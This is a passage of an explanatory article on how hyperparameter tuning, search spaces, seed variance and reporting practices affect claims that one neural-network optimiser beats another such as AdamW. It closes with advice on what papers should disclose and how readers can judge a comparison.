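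This weakens the finding that DiLoCo is best with few trials. A search space concentrated near NAdamW's good settings would reduce its failures too, and might remove DiLoCo's advantage. The comparison between NAdamW and Muon is somewhat safer because both had broad search spaces. But NAdamW's search included dropout and label smoothing (which makes the training labels less absolute), while Muon's held both fixed. Tuning them may have helped NAdamW find a better compromise.

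Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute part of the difference in failure rates to the number of hyperparameters, since methods with more of them are harder to tune in a fixed number of trials. But the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its summary of the results lists three hyperparameters for NAdamW and five for Muon, while its description of the search spaces lists seven and nine.

### Which hyperparameters prevent a good default

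To find which hyperparameters need the most care, the same study compares the settings in the best 10% of trials with all the settings sampled. Its importance index is the average distance the sampled values would have to move to match the distribution of the best ones, divided by the width of the range. If good values are spread evenly over the range, the index is zero.

The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters, and most methods were also sensitive to momentum. For NAdamW, the learning rates in the best 5% of trials hardly overlapped between the two speech recognisers, although both train on the same recordings. For AdEMAMix, the best learning rates for MRI reconstruction did not overlap with those for two other workloads. No single default learning rate could therefore be among the best on all of these workloads.

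The importance index also depends on the search space. If the best trials all use the same value of a hyperparameter, the index is 0.25 when that value is in the middle of an evenly sampled range and 0.5 when it is at either end. Moving the range can therefore double a hyperparameter's apparent importance without changing how precisely someone has to set it. The overlap between the best learning rates is easier to interpret because it compares workloads within the same range.

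## How to report and read an optimiser comparison

If a result depends on both the update rule and how it was tuned, a paper that reports only the result leaves out part of the method. Each item in this table can change which optimiser wins or how large its advantage looks, so a paper should report all of them for every method, including the baseline.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
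| The range and scale of each tuned hyperparameter, and the values of the fixed ones | A search space can exclude a method's good settings |
| How the researchers chose the ranges, including exploratory trials | Narrowing a range in advance is also tuning |
| The number of trials, and how failed runs count | Some methods gain more than others from extra trials |
| The tuning goal | The setting with the lowest final error may be slow to reach an easier target |
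| The selected values, and whether any lies at the edge of its range | A value at an edge suggests that better ones lie outside |
| Results at several tuning budgets | The winner after five trials may lose after 50 |
| New runs of the selected setting with several seeds | The winning trial was probably lucky as well as good |
| The compute spent on tuning | It can outweigh the saving in the final run |

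Most of these items require no extra training. A researcher who records every trial already has the first five and the last. With random search, the best-of-$k$ formulas also give the results at smaller budgets.

Two recent surveys ask for much the same information. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, adds that researchers should state whether they chose settings by training loss, validation loss or performance on later tasks, and should plot how sensitive the result is to the learning rate and weight decay. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) asks researchers to report the regions of the search space where runs failed. It also advises them to choose the budget metric before they know which optimiser wins, since they could otherwise pick steps or hours, whichever favours their method.

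*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* reports its tuning almost fully, so readers can judge its choices. It gives the grids, the number of trials (100 per optimiser on two tasks and 50 on the other two), the ten selected values that lie at the edge of a grid, and the total compute of about 1,400 GPU-hours. It also states that each trial ran for only 20% of the full training length, and the best setting for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

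### Two reasonable searches with opposite conclusions

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies how an honest researcher can reach a false conclusion by tuning hyperparameters. It repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wilson and colleagues and finds, as Choi and colleagues did, that Adam's disadvantage disappears once $\epsilon$ is also tuned.

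Each set of results looked statistically convincing because the confidence intervals measured only the variation between runs within one search, so they did not reveal the problem. Repeating the experiment exactly would have given the same misleading answer, because the search space would have been the same.

To define the problem, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead a reader. The demon can run any permitted search, choose the ranges and seeds, and delete results it dislikes, but it has only a limited expected time $t$. Let $p$ be a conclusion such as "SGD does better than Adam". Write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the reader concludes $p$" and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring this about in time $t$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

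$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p),$$

which means that the demon cannot get the reader to believe $p$ and also have been able to get the reader to believe the opposite. The demon stands for the worst case. A well-meaning researcher who happens to pick an unlucky range can mislead readers in the same way.

Their defence is to believe $p$ only if the results support it and no permitted search within time $t$ could have supported the opposite. Nobody can check every search, so they propose a practical version for random search. The researcher runs $K \times R$ trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, draws a conclusion from each group, and accepts it only if all the groups agree.

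They proved that this works if $R$ is at least $\sqrt{t\,e^{\gamma K}/K}$, where $e^{\gamma}$ is the largest factor by which two permitted search distributions can differ in how likely they make any setting. The number of trials needed grows more slowly than the demon's budget, but it can still be very large. With groups of ten trials and distributions that differ by at most a factor of two, defending against a demon with a million trials takes about 100,000 trials.

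The condition on the distributions is also very restrictive. If one search can draw a value that another can't, the factor is infinite, so the guarantee covers only searches over the same region. It doesn't cover the paper's motivating example, in which one search fixed $\epsilon$ and the other varied it.

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on the CIFAR-10 problem, with 200 search results per optimiser. They drew 11 results and took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows how often the verdict was that the simpler method did not beat Adam, and what a reader would conclude at three levels of caution.

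| Comparison | Share of verdicts | 75% agreement required | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 78.8% | SGD is not better | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Heavy-ball momentum and Adam | 83.2% | Momentum is not better | Momentum is not better | No conclusion |

The option of drawing no conclusion is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since few optimiser papers allow for it. The particular result is less informative about Adam, because the search used $\epsilon$ between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum in that range, so a near-tie is unsurprising.

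The paper's simpler advice is that researchers should explain how they chose their search ranges and widen them until performance gets worse. They could also run a second search over a different but equally defensible search space. If a different optimiser wins, the first result depended on the choice of space.

### Luck in the seeds and in the search

A second search of the same space would pick different settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much this changes the results on five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and a problem in immunology. For each of three search methods, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials and kept all other sources of randomness fixed. On average, the results varied about as much as they did between different starting weights. The largest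 source of variation was the choice of examples for training and testing, which most optimiser benchmarks never vary.

A common practice is to search once and then train the selected setting with several seeds. This doesn't average out the luck of the search, because every run uses the same selected setting. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs that share a search, the variance of the average of $k$ runs is

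$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Only the first term shrinks as $k$ grows. With $\rho=0.5$, the average of 100 runs has a variance of $0.505\,\sigma^2$, about the same as the average of two independent runs. Similarly, Bouthillier and colleagues found that in practice, varying only the starting weights was never more informative than two complete repetitions of the search and training, even on the task where it worked best.

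One hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for one search followed by 100 training runs. As a compromise, the researchers recommend searching once and then varying everything else, including the data split and the order of the examples. This was as informative as two to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task.

They also simulated how often a comparison gives the wrong answer. Comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. They propose estimating the probability that method A beats method B in a random pair of runs. A should count as better only if chance is unlikely to explain its advantage and the probability could plausibly be at least 75%. With 50 pairs, this test produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of worthwhile improvements.

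Using the same seeds for both methods can make a small difference easier to detect. On a molecule dataset in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, SOAP's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 2.066 and AdamW's was 2.072, each with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The difference was consistent within seeds even though it was smaller than the standard deviation, because all the optimisers' perplexities rose or fell together from seed to seed. With only three seeds, this is still modest evidence.

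Luck also favours whichever method had more trials. Suppose that two optimisers are equally good, that every setting in both search spaces has a true error of 23%, and that seeds add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best trial then looks better than it is by these average amounts:

| Trials | Average luck in the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 points |
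| 20 | 0.19 points |
| 100 | 0.25 points |

A method with 100 trials would appear to beat one with five by 0.13 points, although there is no difference between them. Training both selected settings again with new seeds removes this false advantage. The longer search may still have found a better setting, so the paper still needs to state the number of trials.

Noise can also lead a search to the wrong setting. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) compared rankings of candidates with a reference ranking based on 100 seeds. A ranking from a single seed missed 41% of the top 100 candidates in the reference ranking. A ranking from ten seeds missed 25%, and one from a second set of 100 seeds still missed 17%. Testing a shortlist of settings with several seeds is therefore safer than trusting the single best trial.

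With a limited budget, researchers have to choose between trying more hyperparameter settings and running more seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of programs that learn to control robots and play games, found that extra seeds cannot make up for a poor search. On continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms kept changing after their best scores began to level off. The paper recommends 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. That figure may not carry over to optimisers, but the warning about rankings probably does, because a ranking can depend on small differences in score.

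### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a paper announces that "optimiser X trains 1.5 times faster than AdamW". (The optimiser and all the numbers here are invented.) The details are scattered through its appendix, and each one narrows the claim:

| Detail | What the claim becomes |
|---|---|
| X reached a loss of 3.20 in 8,000 steps, and AdamW took 12,000 | X needed a third fewer steps to reach a loss of 3.20 |
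| Each step of X takes 10% longer | X reached that loss in 27% less time |
| The only workload was a language model with 300 million weights | It did so on one language model of this size |
| AdamW's schedule lasted 12,000 steps, and the researchers tried no shorter one | X was faster than a 12,000-step AdamW run, which may not be AdamW's fastest route to 3.20 |
| X had 60 trials over three hyperparameters, and AdamW had 12 over the learning rate alone | X was faster than a less thoroughly tuned AdamW |
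| AdamW's best learning rate was the highest one tried | A higher rate might have made AdamW faster |
| The researchers trained each selected setting once | The size of the gap is uncertain |

The evidence supports this version:

*On a language model with 300 million weights, one run of X reached a loss of 3.20 in 27% less time than one 12,000-step run of AdamW. X had 60 tuning trials over three hyperparameters. AdamW had 12 over its learning rate, and the best rate was the highest tried.*

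The new version is longer and less exciting, but the researchers can use it to decide what to do next. They could give AdamW 60 trials over a wider space, try shorter schedules, and repeat both methods with five new seeds. If AdamW then reached 3.20 in 9,700 steps and X still took 8,000, X would be about 1.1 times as fast after allowing for its slower steps. The researchers could then drop most of the qualifications about tuning, but they would still need the one about the workload.

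### Reading a paper that omits its protocol

A missing tuning protocol weakens the comparison between two methods more than it weakens the individual results. If X reached a loss of 3.20 with published settings, other people can use those settings, and the result shows that X can do at least this well on that workload. The baseline's result also shows only that it can do at least that well, and its best possible result may be much better.

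Readers can therefore check whether other researchers have reached a lower loss with AdamW on the same model, data and training length. If they have, the baseline was weak. If X beats the best published AdamW result on a popular workload, the evidence for X is fairly good even without a description of the tuning, because many people have in effect tuned the baseline.

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rival. If their method still loses to AdamW, or only ties with it, unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the result. A narrow win is much less informative, because unequal tuning could account for it.

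Another check is to compare the gap between optimisers with the usual effects of seeds and tuning. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 125 million weights using four optimisers and three seeds per optimiser. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006, and the paper's new method beat AdamW by 0.032. Seed noise cannot explain a gap that large, but differences in tuning might. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, fair tuning removed most of the advantages that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW.

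Readers can sometimes infer how the optimisers were tuned from the selected hyperparameter values. Identical learning rates for two different update rules, or AdamW values that match a well-known recipe, suggest that nobody tuned the baseline for this workload. Published code may also contain the original search ranges. If neither the values nor the code is available, readers can reasonably conclude that the new optimiser is worth trying, but not that it is better.

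### How much papers disclose

The closest audits of reporting cover neighbouring fields, not optimiser papers. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a natural language processing conference. They found that 74% gave the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% described the search method, 10% the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Readers of most of these papers therefore could not judge the search that produced the reported values.

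Conferences then introduced a checklist with separate questions on ranges, trials and selection methods. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses from 2020 and 2021 and found higher reporting rates than in the 2018 sample on eight of the ten comparable items. Authors filled in the checklist themselves, so the true improvement is probably smaller. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they provided code for 39% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 28%.

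A later checklist asks for less detail. It combines the experimental setup, the hyperparameter search and the best values in one question, so authors can answer yes without giving the ranges or the number of trials. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the responses for 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. Authors who answer yes must cite a section of their paper, and the cited section sometimes does not address the question. (Their example concerns a question about risks, not tuning.)

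*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA, which adapts a language model by training small added matrices. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and matrix size together. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the final result, so readers could not tell whether the ranges searched had covered each method's best settings. When Lee and colleagues properly tuned the original LoRA and nine variants, the ten methods' best results were within 1–2% of one another.

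Results at several budgets are rarer still. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audited 40 papers on Bayesian optimisation, a field in which the number of trials is central. Only one varied anything related to the budget, and only partly.

Disclosing a tuning protocol lets readers find its problems, even though it doesn't make the protocol sound. *Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning* (2026), which introduces an optimiser, explains that the researchers chose learning rates with one seed and then tested the best candidates with two new seeds, which is a sensible way to reduce the effect of luck. On several tasks, however, they chose the settings by test results. They argue that the relative improvements remain valid because every optimiser was treated the same way. This need not be true, because a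 method whose results vary more between settings gains more from choosing the luckiest setting on the test data.

### Objections to full reporting

The complaint that only large laboratories can afford these practices is partly fair for repeated searches and large numbers of seeds. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* repeated only its smallest runs, because a single run of its largest model took 120,000 steps. This is a reasonable compromise if the paper reports it, although noise at a small scale is only a rough guide to noise at a larger one.

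The complaint is a weak argument against disclosure, since writing down the ranges and the number of trials takes almost no effort. A small group can also limit its claim to fewer optimisers and tasks. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* used 1,400 GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on one GPU, to test seven optimisers on four tasks. Testing two optimisers on one task would take far less. Ranganath accepts that exhaustive tuning may be impossible for large language models and asks only that papers state the limits clearly.

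Others may find heavily qualified results too hard to use. Li and colleagues say that several of their benchmark's findings are relative to its protocol, which tuned only the optimisers' hyperparameters and kept the network, data and schedule fixed. A practitioner with a different schedule may reasonably wonder how to use such a finding.

Leaving out the conditions would only hide the cases in which the finding fails. Researchers can make conditional results easier to use by choosing conditions that match common situations, such as one run with default settings, 20 trials on a new task, and a long search for a model that a team will train many times. A headline needs to mention only the conditions that change which optimiser wins, and the rest can go in an appendix. If the same optimiser wins in all three situations, researchers can simply say so.

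The hardest problem is that equal numbers of trials do not mean equal effort. A new method's trials may take longer, which a paper can address by reporting compute as well as trials. The method's designers also know where its good settings lie, and their search ranges may reflect months of earlier experiments. Describing that exploratory work partly addresses both of these advantages. AlgoPerf avoids some of the difficulty by having each team tune its own entry, but an ordinary paper has no rival team to tune the baselines.

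Researchers working alone can instead test whether more tuning would have helped the baseline. Suppose that X leads AdamW by 0.020 after 50 trials each, and that AdamW's last 25 trials improved its expected best loss by only 0.001. A few more trials in the same search space are then unlikely to close the gap. If those 25 trials improved it by 0.015, AdamW was still improving and the comparison was made too early. This check doesn't cover settings outside the search space, so researchers should also widen AdamW's ranges and see whether the result changes.
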